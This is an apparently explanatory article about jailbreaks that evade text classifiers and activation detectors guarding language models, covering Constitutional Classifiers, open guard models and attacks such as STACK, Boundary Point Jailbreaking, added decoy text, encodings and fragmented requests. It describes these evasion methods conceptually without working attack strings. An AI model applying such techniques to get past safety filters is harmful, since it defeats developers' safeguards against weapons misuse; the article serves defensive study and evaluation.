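# Jailbreaks that get past input and output filters, and detectors that read a model's internal activations

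## What filters around a language model check, and what counts as getting past them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its developer wants it to withhold, such as working instructions for a biological weapon or for an attack on a computer network. Developers first try to prevent this by training the model to refuse. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 published attacks and ran nine of them against two recent small models, concluded that a model that reliably refuses plain harmful questions may still answer a carefully built one. So the companies with the strongest models, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, also place filters around them. A filter is a detector, separate from the model's own refusals, that scores what the user asks or what the model answers and stops the exchange when the score is too high.

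Most filters read text. Some newer ones read the numbers that the guarded model computes internally, and their makers hope these filters will be harder to fool. Measurements can test this, but they are difficult to interpret without some idea of where each filter sits and what an attacker has to achieve.

### The path of a request

A request to a guarded model usually goes through an input check first. The standard tool is a text classifier (also called a guard model), a second language model trained to score text for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. On Anthropic's Claude Fable models, the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models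 in your conversation with Fable models*, so text the user never wrote can cause a block. If the check flags something, the Fable model does not answer, and in most cases a less capable Claude model takes over the request.

A request that passes the input check reaches the model, which may still refuse it because of its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two. The idea is that an attack that beats one layer should not beat the other for the same reason.

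If the model does not refuse, it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations encode what the model has extracted from the text, such as its language, its subject and what is likely to come next. The model turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, the system picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. Ordinarily the system discards the intermediate activations after using them in this calculation, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains.

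A filter can read either the text or the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes before it produces each word. A text classifier has to process the text with a model of its own, whereas an activation detector reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed, so it needs very little extra computation. The most common kind of activation detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Only whoever runs the model can attach an activation detector, and each detector fits only one model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

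The output check usually runs while the answer is still appearing, because chat users expect to see words immediately. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off when the estimate crosses a set threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later design, which uses an exchange classifier. This classifier first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause the answer when the model seems about to produce something harmful; a separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI also runs a fast classifier that looks for sensitive topics in every conversation and passes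 what it finds to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the answer breaks the rules.

The software around the classifiers matters as much as the classifiers themselves. During the public testing of Anthropic's first system, one participant appeared to have got past it completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. When a model acts as an agent, using tools and storing notes over many steps, a check on the final answer can come too late. Mia and colleagues found cases in which the filter blocked the unsafe answer, but planning, memory or tool use had already gone wrong.

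The last check applies to a user's account rather than to single messages. OpenAI sends accounts that trigger its monitors often enough to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human one. It may then apply stricter filters, cut off access to sensitive capabilities, or ban the account. A detector that misses one attempt can therefore still help stop the attacker if it catches enough of the others.

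### Two conditions for success

An attack on a guarded model succeeds only if two things hold together: no detector stops it, and the answer is still useful for the harmful purpose. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters, write this as a conjunction:

$$\text{Assess}(X) = \text{allow} \;\;\wedge\;\; \text{Judge}(R, G) = \text{true}$$

Here X is whatever the filter reads (the prompt, the response or the model's internal features), R is the response, and G is the attacker's harmful goal. If there are several filters, all of them must return "allow". A refusal or a garbled or wrong answer fails the second half of the formula because it doesn't help the attacker.

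This distinction affects how one reads published numbers. Wang and colleagues separate the pass-guardrail rate, the share of attacks that the filter lets through, from the attack success rate, which also requires a harmful response. The first can be high while the second is low. In June 2026, a researcher shared outputs from an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied, as SecurityWeek reported, that overcoming the model's refusals leaves the separate classifiers running, and that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic is an interested party, but any report of a jailbreak should still establish whether the attack got past the filters and whether the output was harmful.

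Sharma and colleagues judged the usefulness of answers with a rubric for each harmful question. A language model wrote the rubric, listing the specific details a full answer would contain, and a grader awarded points for each detail it found. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the points that a model without safeguards earns on the same questions. That threshold is a convention, and a higher one makes every defence look better, so results from papers with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

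Jailbreaking a model often makes its answers worse, a loss usually called the jailbreak tax. The loss varies widely between attacks, so defenders cannot rely on it. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that fragment the request and disguise the answer on Claude Opus 4, using a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In contrast, a universal jailbreak that OpenAI found through automated search barely reduced performance. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

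A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Companies worry about these far more than about jailbreaks that happen to get one answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that an untrained person attempting a long technical process needs correct and detailed help at nearly every step and cannot spot a wrong answer. If every step required a new jailbreak, the work would soon become impractical.

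### Recall, false positives and the rarity of harm

A detector produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Recall alone is almost useless for judging a detector, because one that flags everything has 100% recall. Detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate, for example 1%.

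Harmful requests are rare, and this has consequences that are easy to underrate. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a filter has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 1,000. Of some 1,095 flags, 95 are right, which is under 9%. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and a harmful share h of the traffic, the share of flags that are right is

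$$\frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

When h is one in ten thousand, f dominates the result. Keeping recall at 95% and changing only the false positive rate gives:

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

A false positive rate of 1%, which would be excellent in many other uses of machine learning, would here interrupt ten thousand ordinary users, including students and biologists, to catch 95 harmful exchanges. Filters that block answers therefore have to run at very low rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version.

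A filter can raise more false alarms when a flag disrupts the user less. Some systems form a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute checks everything and sends suspicious cases to one that uses more. The first detector can raise many more false alarms because it doesn't block anyone by itself. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A company may also accept a crude filter for a time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while working on a more precise classifier.

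The 95% recall in the example is close to what a deployed system has achieved. OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% for its biology monitoring and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on test sets it made deliberately difficult. It does not give a false positive rate with these figures, so they don't fully describe the monitor. Even at 95% recall, repeated attempts give an attacker a good chance of success. If each attempt had an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting through, fourteen attempts would give better than even odds that at least one did. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed, though account review may end the attempts early.

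### What the attacker can see, and what a test can show

How much an attacker learns from a failure depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights of the model or the detector and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. With grey-box access, the attacker sees only scores or probabilities, but can still tell a near miss from an attempt that was far off. With black-box access, the attacker sees only an answer, a refusal or a block. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines these three levels, although it calls the middle one "blackbox (with logits)". Companies use "grey-box" more loosely. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on the classifiers' labels,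 none of which ordinary customers get.

Testers ask for this much information because security engineers have long assumed that attackers know a system's design. It also saves time, since a weakness that a tester finds in an afternoon with full feedback might take an outsider weeks to find. But there are many outsiders, and a trick spreads once one of them publishes it.

Tests also differ in when the attacks were made. A static test uses jailbreaks that someone collected beforehand, without the tested detector in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the jailbreak to beat the detector being tested. Static tests take little effort and are repeatable, and most published scores come from them. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much such a score depends on how the test set was made. Automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models. The older GPT-5.6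 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. These figures are for the models alone, without the filters. Sol is certainly weaker, but part of the gap exists because the prompts were written to beat models of its generation. OpenAI had half of the prompts written by an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result more informative. It also ran a separate adaptive test over several turns of conversation, in which Astra again improved on earlier models.

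Machine learning has a long record of defences that worked well against old attacks but failed against new ones. The pattern began with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers published many defences at leading conferences, and others broke them, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Nasr and colleagues find the same pattern in defences against poisoned training data and in methods for making models forget. They argue that researchers working on language models then neglected this lesson and went back to testing defences on fixed lists of known jailbreaks.

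One study tested each of twelve published defences with the attack method most likely to work against it: gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model proposes changes, or people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. Attack success had originally been reported as near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a static test and 96% of the adaptive ones. Four of the twelve were stand-alone filters. When the search received the filter's confidence score as feedback, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

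These results apply only partly to the filters around Claude or GPT. The four filters were meant for prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, and at least three of them were small models, much weaker than the classifiers that Anthropic trains. None of the twelve defences was an activation detector. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. But much of a company's aim is to increase that effort. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

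The reason static scores mislead does carry over. A detector learns from examples, and a fixed test set tends to resemble those examples. An attacker's inputs don't have to resemble them, and the attacker will discard every attempt that fails and keep the one that works. A good static score is therefore closer to a minimum requirement than to evidence of robustness. Surviving an automated adaptive attack is better evidence but still incomplete. On a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

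Testing of GPT-5.6 produced both kinds of result. With the universal jailbreak that had left its abilities almost intact, the model solved 10.0% of the cybersecurity tasks when OpenAI first ran the attack against the full safeguards, and 0% after the company strengthened them. The UK AI Security Institute, which adapted its attacks and had extra access, still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it received, and the institute expects further testing to find more like them.

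## Text classifiers: how they decide and how they are attacked directly

To make a text classifier, a developer defines what counts as harmful, collects harmful and harmless examples, further trains (fine-tunes) an existing language model on them, and picks a threshold. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 illustrate these steps well because Sharma and colleagues described how they built the classifiers and also paid people to attack them.

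### From a written policy to a score

Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts a subject into forbidden and permitted categories. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions. Because the rules are plain text, the company can rewrite them and generate new training data to cover new dangers it is worried about.

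The examples came from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse. It wrote questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. Anthropic then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the originals, changing the surrounding instructions and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, often combining several of these methods. These variations change the wording but keep the meaning, which pushes the classifier to learn the content instead of the phrasing. More examples came from a model that was given descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked to invent new ones. Harmless text from outside contractors helped limit false alarms.

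Fine-tuning the input classifier was fairly simple, since it reads a finished prompt and gives a verdict. The output classifier has to judge an answer that is still appearing. Anthropic gave it a small extra layer that produces a score at every token, and trained it on answers of T tokens, each with a label y (harmful or harmless), to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

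At every token, the sum penalises the gap between the score so far and the label of the whole answer. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of that gap. The other term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

There is a complication, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. In use, what counts is the highest score so far:

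$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma\big(z(t_{1:\tau})\big)$$

Here z is the raw score at a token, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training on this maximum matches how the system works in practice, but it makes learning unstable because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal. Anthropic therefore started with the plain score at each token and, over the first three quarters of training, shifted to the maximum.

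In this first design, the output classifier does not receive the prompt. This prevents text in the prompt from misleading it directly, but leaves the classifier unable to interpret an answer in a code that the prompt set up. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. Anthropic's later exchange classifier avoids the problem by processing the prompt and the answer together.

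Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds last. They tried many pairs, with one threshold for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### A robust prototype and a usable successor

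Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs such contests, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by classifiers that Anthropic had made from the same model. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

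The attackers who submitted the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest component, which in this contest was the rubric.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. A filter that blocks that much should also be hard to get past. Anthropic then built a usable version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The guarded system blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared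 with 14% for the model alone. The increase in refusals was more noticeable among chemistry questions.

So the human attackers tested the impractical version, while the practical version was evaluated on a static test. A later seven-day public contest gave a less reassuring result. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that four participants extracted harmful answers to the contest's eight questions, one of them with a fully universal jailbreak, after about 3,700 hours of collective effort.

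Sharma and colleagues also reran a tenth of the contest's prompts with different parts of the defence in place. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own refusals. That rate is low because many participants had altered the questions so much that even a model without any safety training gave a useful answer only 16% of the time. The input classifier provided most of the protection in this test, cutting the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

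In a separate experiment with five sizes of classifier, robustness rose steadily with size. It also rose with the amount of training data and generally with the number of methods used to rewrite that data. A company can therefore make a classifier more robust by enlarging it or by expanding and varying its training data, but a larger classifier needs more computation for every request, including harmless ones.

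### Open guard models and unfamiliar prompts

Many developers who cannot train their own classifier use an open guard model, whose weights anyone can download. The training sets for these models have grown quickly, from about 14,000 examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026, according to *TRACE* (2026). Most of these guards have between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and check for a fixed list of harms. A few accept a policy that the operator writes, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters.

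Recent guards with similar average scores on public benchmarks can differ widely on particular groups of tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports averages over seven groups of tests of 82.1 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 81.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard. In one of those groups, Qwen3Guard scores 64.1 and gpt-oss-safeguard scores 86.9.

Benchmark scores may not carry over to new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. About half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research work. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only about 6.5 percentage points.

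Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts or close variants of them. That may well be right, but the new prompts were also subtler, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either one should concern someone choosing a guard. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so a drop of 57 points is far too large to be due to chance.

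*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guards in a single run on plain requests, altered requests and models' answers. The table below shows the results for three widely used guards. Each cell gives the share of harmless cases that the guard flagged, followed by the share of harmful cases that it missed.

| Guard | Plain requests | Altered requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2% / 43% | 8% / 38% | 1% / 66% |
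| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 7% / 38% | 24% / 16% | 5% / 69% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 4% / 26% | 7% / 39% | 0% / 42% |

Llama Guard 4 misses only 16% of harmful altered requests, a lower rate than for plain ones. But it also flags nearly a quarter of harmless altered requests, so it is probably reacting in part to the alteration itself. All three guards miss more than 40% of harmful answers. The developers of a competing guard made the comparison and chose the test material, so the exact ranking is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

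Guards also differ in which attacks they miss. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards from Meta, Llama Guard 4 and the much lighter PromptGuard, along with OpenAI's public moderation service. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, Llama Guard 4 caught 54%, PromptGuard 44% and OpenAI's service 49%. On a well-known role-play jailbreak, PromptGuard caught everything and Llama Guard 4 about half. When requests were written in one common encoding, Llama Guard 4 caught all of them and PromptGuard none. Chang and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, but that wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. A guard apparently does well on the kinds of text its makers thought to include in its training data.

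Specialised training does not always help, either. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, compared Google's general model Gemma 2 with ShieldGemma, a guard that Google had fine-tuned from it. Gemma 2, given written instructions and a few examples, was the better guard overall against three known attacks.

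### Can a filter weaker than its model ever be enough?

A text classifier is a different model from the one it guards, and usually a smaller one. Anthropic went from Sonnet to Haiku to save computation, and McKenzie and colleagues kept every guard in their experiments smaller than the guarded model because they expected real deployments to do the same. A smaller model may fail to understand something that the larger one understands, and disguised requests exploit this. Because the two models also have different weights, a string of text that distorts the classifier's score may have no effect on the guarded model's answer.

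Better training can narrow these gaps, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general it cannot close them completely. The main theorem concerns filters that read prompts and run significantly faster than the model behind them. The filter's designers may query the model while building the filter but cannot see inside it. The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, and there must be a great many different innocent prompts. Under these conditions, for some model and some way of writing harmful prompts, no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

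The proof rests on time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can speed up by using more machines. The classic version computes

$$f(n, r) = r^{\,2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where p and q are large primes, r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. Anyone who knows only n has to square r over and over, t times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q, and so can first reduce the huge exponent to

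$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$$

and then compute r to the power e, which takes very few steps. Ball and colleagues choose t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not.

They then use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request, which makes it look like a random string. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random numbers to choose each next word, and here it uses the encrypted string instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt and is practically as likely to occur. The model in the proof recovers the encrypted string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter lacks the time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

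No real language model behaves like this. The theorem is that some model defeats every fast filter, and that model exists only for the proof. Ball and colleagues grant that it is contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The warning is fair, but it is not evidence that today's filters fail for this reason.

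The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is also open to question. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone with an equally capable filter would simply use it in place of the model, but this assumes that the operator does not trust the model. Anthropic's prototype used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard another, which was expensive but sensible because the classifier had the narrower job. Two other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time (roughly, any practical algorithm), but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key.

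For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof relies on a special definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful because of something hidden in it that no efficient filter can find. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as it mostly is in instructions for making a weapon, at least in plain language. The theorem is more relevant to cases such as a business plan that quietly discriminates against certain customers.

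*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, citing these theorems to argue that developers who cannot verify a model's alignment cannot fall back on monitoring it either. The theorems rule out a guarantee that would hold for every possible model, but they give little information about how often a good classifier fails on a real one, which has to be measured by experiment. They also apply to filters outside the model. The model in the main proof has to decrypt the request before it can answer, so the plain request appears in its internal computation, which a text filter cannot access. The theorem does not settle whether a detector with access to that computation would recognise the request.

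### Added text and instructions to the classifier

Real attacks on classifiers don't need cryptography. In the simplest kind, the attacker leaves the harmful request in plain words and adds other text that lowers the classifier's score. This can work because the score depends on every token, even those unrelated to harm. Training examples cover only a tiny part of all possible text, and a classifier's behaviour on text very unlike those examples is largely accidental. The added text often looks like random fragments, and an attacker with white-box or grey-box access can search for it systematically.

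Another kind of attack works because most guards are language models and may follow instructions in the text they are supposed to judge. Young found two guards that sometimes responded to a harmful prompt by writing harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. One was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the guard whose accuracy had dropped least on new prompts. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) studies a related weakness, in which added material leads a guard to judge a decoy instead of the real request. The experiments covered six guards, from the smallest Qwen3Guard to gpt-oss-safeguard.

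Developers can retrain a guard against a trick once they know about it. One guard retrained this way cleared only 67 of 7,032 attacked inputs (just under 1%). The decoys in those inputs were new to it, but the underlying trick was the same. An attacker who searches automatically is not limited to tricks the defenders have already seen.

### Attackers that learn during the attack

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RED-TTT*, test this kind of persistence using a small, 7-billion-parameter attacking model with only black-box access to its target. Earlier methods either kept sampling from a fixed attacking model or showed it the results of past attempts. RED-TTT changes the attacking model's weights between rounds, separately for each harmful request, so that it gets better at that request. Both RED-TTT and the comparison method, which involves no learning, get 120 attempts per request.

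In most of the experiments, the target had no filter. In one set, Hu and colleagues placed a guard in front of Llama-3-8B and counted a prompt as a failure if the guard flagged it, so the attacking model learned to get past both the guard and the target. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Input guard | One attempt | 120 attempts, no learning | 120 attempts, Red-TTT |
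|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 6.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% |

The guards cut the success rate of a single attempt by a third to a half, but cut Red-TTT's by only a fifth to a quarter. A benchmark that tries each harmful request only once will therefore overrate a guard considerably. Whether the guard came from the same model family as the target, as Llama Guard 3 did, made little difference, so the attack was not exploiting a weakness the two shared.

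The absolute success rates overstate how well the attack works. An automatic judge scored the attempts, and the attacking model received its scores during the attack. In the main experiment on Llama-3-8B without a guard, the success rate was 66.0% by the usual criterion and 31.0% under an independent judge that also required the answer to be useful. Hu and colleagues do not give the guards' false positive rates, and they tested no output filter or commercial classifier. But 120 attempts per request is few enough that someone with a handful of accounts could make them in an afternoon.

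### Beating the layers one at a time

Companies stack filters so that an attack has to pass all of them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this helps less if the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt. As an idealised example, suppose there are three layers and a random attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing each, independently of the others. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million tries to pass all three. An attacker who can see where each attempt stopped, and can keep whatever worked on the earlier layers, needs about a hundred tries per layer, or three hundred in total.

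To test this, McKenzie and colleagues built a system from the open model Qwen3-14B, with an input classifier and an output classifier both made from Gemma 2. They set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, which is far too many for a real product and favours the defender. The best existing attack they tried, which rephrases requests persuasively without regard to filters, failed on every question in a set of unambiguously dangerous ones. Their staged attack, STACK, finds a way past each layer separately and then combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of the questions. The attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but not the classifiers' scores.

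They then tried the attack without even that information. They developed additions that fooled the classifiers of a stand-in system they fully controlled, then reused them on the real target. This succeeded on 33% of the questions and took 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 507 for the stronger version. The target received only about 40 queries per question, few enough that a monitoring team might not notice.

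This result supports only limited conclusions about commercial systems. The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. The text that defeated the classifiers also distracted the guarded model, which complied less often than it did under persuasion alone without filters. The output classifier also scored only complete answers. A classifier that scores an answer as it is generated, as Anthropic's does, processes the harmful part before any misleading text added at the end, and McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against such a classifier. However, they report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately.

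McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to make refusals from every layer look the same, and to run every request through all the layers so that response times don't reveal which one blocked it. At the time, Claude Opus 4's interface stated which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs. Identical refusals also keep honest users from learning why they were blocked, for example when a chemistry question triggers a false alarm. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against releasing a guard, or a close relative of it, to the public, because attackers could practise on it.

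### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, published in February 2026 by Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is an attack on commercial text classifiers that needs less information than STACK. It uses only one bit per query, indicating whether the classifier flagged the exchange. The attack searches for text that, placed before a harmful request, keeps the classifier from flagging it.

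With so little feedback, it is hard to tell whether a change has helped. If the current attempt is far from success, the classifier flags it both before and after the change, and the attacker learns nothing. Davies and colleagues get around this by working up from easier targets and by testing changes on borderline cases, the "boundary points" that give the method its name, where a small improvement is enough to flip the verdict. In a trial on a simple classifier they had set up, the full method was on average five times faster than one that used easier targets alone, and trying random text made no progress. They withheld the resulting text and many of the details that make the method work on real systems.

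In November 2025 they ran it against the Constitutional Classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier of GPT-5, both on biological misuse. Developing the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's. The trial classifier had taken 25,000 to 30,000 queries to break, so the commercial ones took more than twenty times as many. The extra queries add little to the price of an attack, because each one cost about a twentieth of a cent or less.

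The researchers used a rubric of technical details to score how useful the answers were, on questions held out from the search. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%. With it, Claude averaged 25.5%, which rose to 68% when the researchers added simple prompting to draw out fuller answers. GPT-5 averaged 75.6% with the attack alone. These averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate the expected score of a single attempt. But an attacker can try again, and the best of 50 attempts per question averaged 39.9% for Claude (80.4% with the added prompting) and 94.3% for GPT-5.

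Perhaps the most worrying result is that the attack carried over to unseen questions. In the trial, the researchers optimised the text against a single harmful question, and as the search went on, the text also worked increasingly well on others, including questions on unrelated subjects. They saw similar transfer with both commercial systems. An attacker therefore has to run the resource-intensive search only once to get a universal jailbreak. Nobody has fully explained why the transfer is so strong. One guess is that the added text shifts the classifier's score in much the same way whatever follows it.

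Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack and confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind on these classifiers. Earlier successes had depended on skilled people. Davies and colleagues still relied on a jailbreak found by a person to get past the guarded model's own refusals, but they consider this the easier part because people do it routinely.

The $330 is not the full price of a jailbreak, because developing the method also took months of expert work. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop people with less skill and patience. Experienced research engineers who tried to rebuild the attack from the published paper found that this would take substantial further research. The method also assumes that the classifier returns the same result for the same text every time, and Davies and colleagues did not test it on classifiers with much randomness.

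Their accounts were also exempt from bans, which would probably have stopped an ordinary customer long before the search finished. Davies and colleagues doubt that any classifier judging one exchange at a time can fully stop the attack, although some changes could slow it. They recommend looking across many queries, because hundreds of thousands of near-identical requests, a large share of them flagged, should be easy to spot. This works only during the search, because once the text exists, someone else can use it from a new account with a handful of queries.

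## Requests that are disguised or divided into harmless parts

The attacks in the previous section mostly left the harmful request in plain words and lowered the score a classifier gave it. Some attackers instead disguise the request so that the filter cannot recognize the harm in it. Others divide a task into parts, or ask for something that is harmful only because of how they plan to use it, so that no single message contains anything harmful.

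### Harm that the filter cannot read

Large language models learn many languages, scripts and codes from their training text, and they can often use a new code when given instructions for it. A filter built from a smaller model has less of this ability. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap in comprehension between the guarded model and its moderator.

Nakka and Saxena (2025), in *BitBypass*, encoded a small part of each harmful prompt and tested five older guards, including OpenAI's moderation service and the first three versions of Llama Guard. Depending on the guard and the set of prompts, between 0% and 18% of the prompts got past in plain form, compared with between 22% and 93% when partly encoded. Llama Guard 2 and 3 held up better than the other three.

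Developers can train a guard on a known encoding, as the makers of some newer guards evidently have. But they can't cover every possible code, because an attacker can make up a new one in the prompt.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two ways attackers had got past Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a longer harmless text and has the model put them together, so the input classifier never receives the assembled question. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words. Attackers could combine the two to hide the question from the input classifier and the answer from the output classifier.

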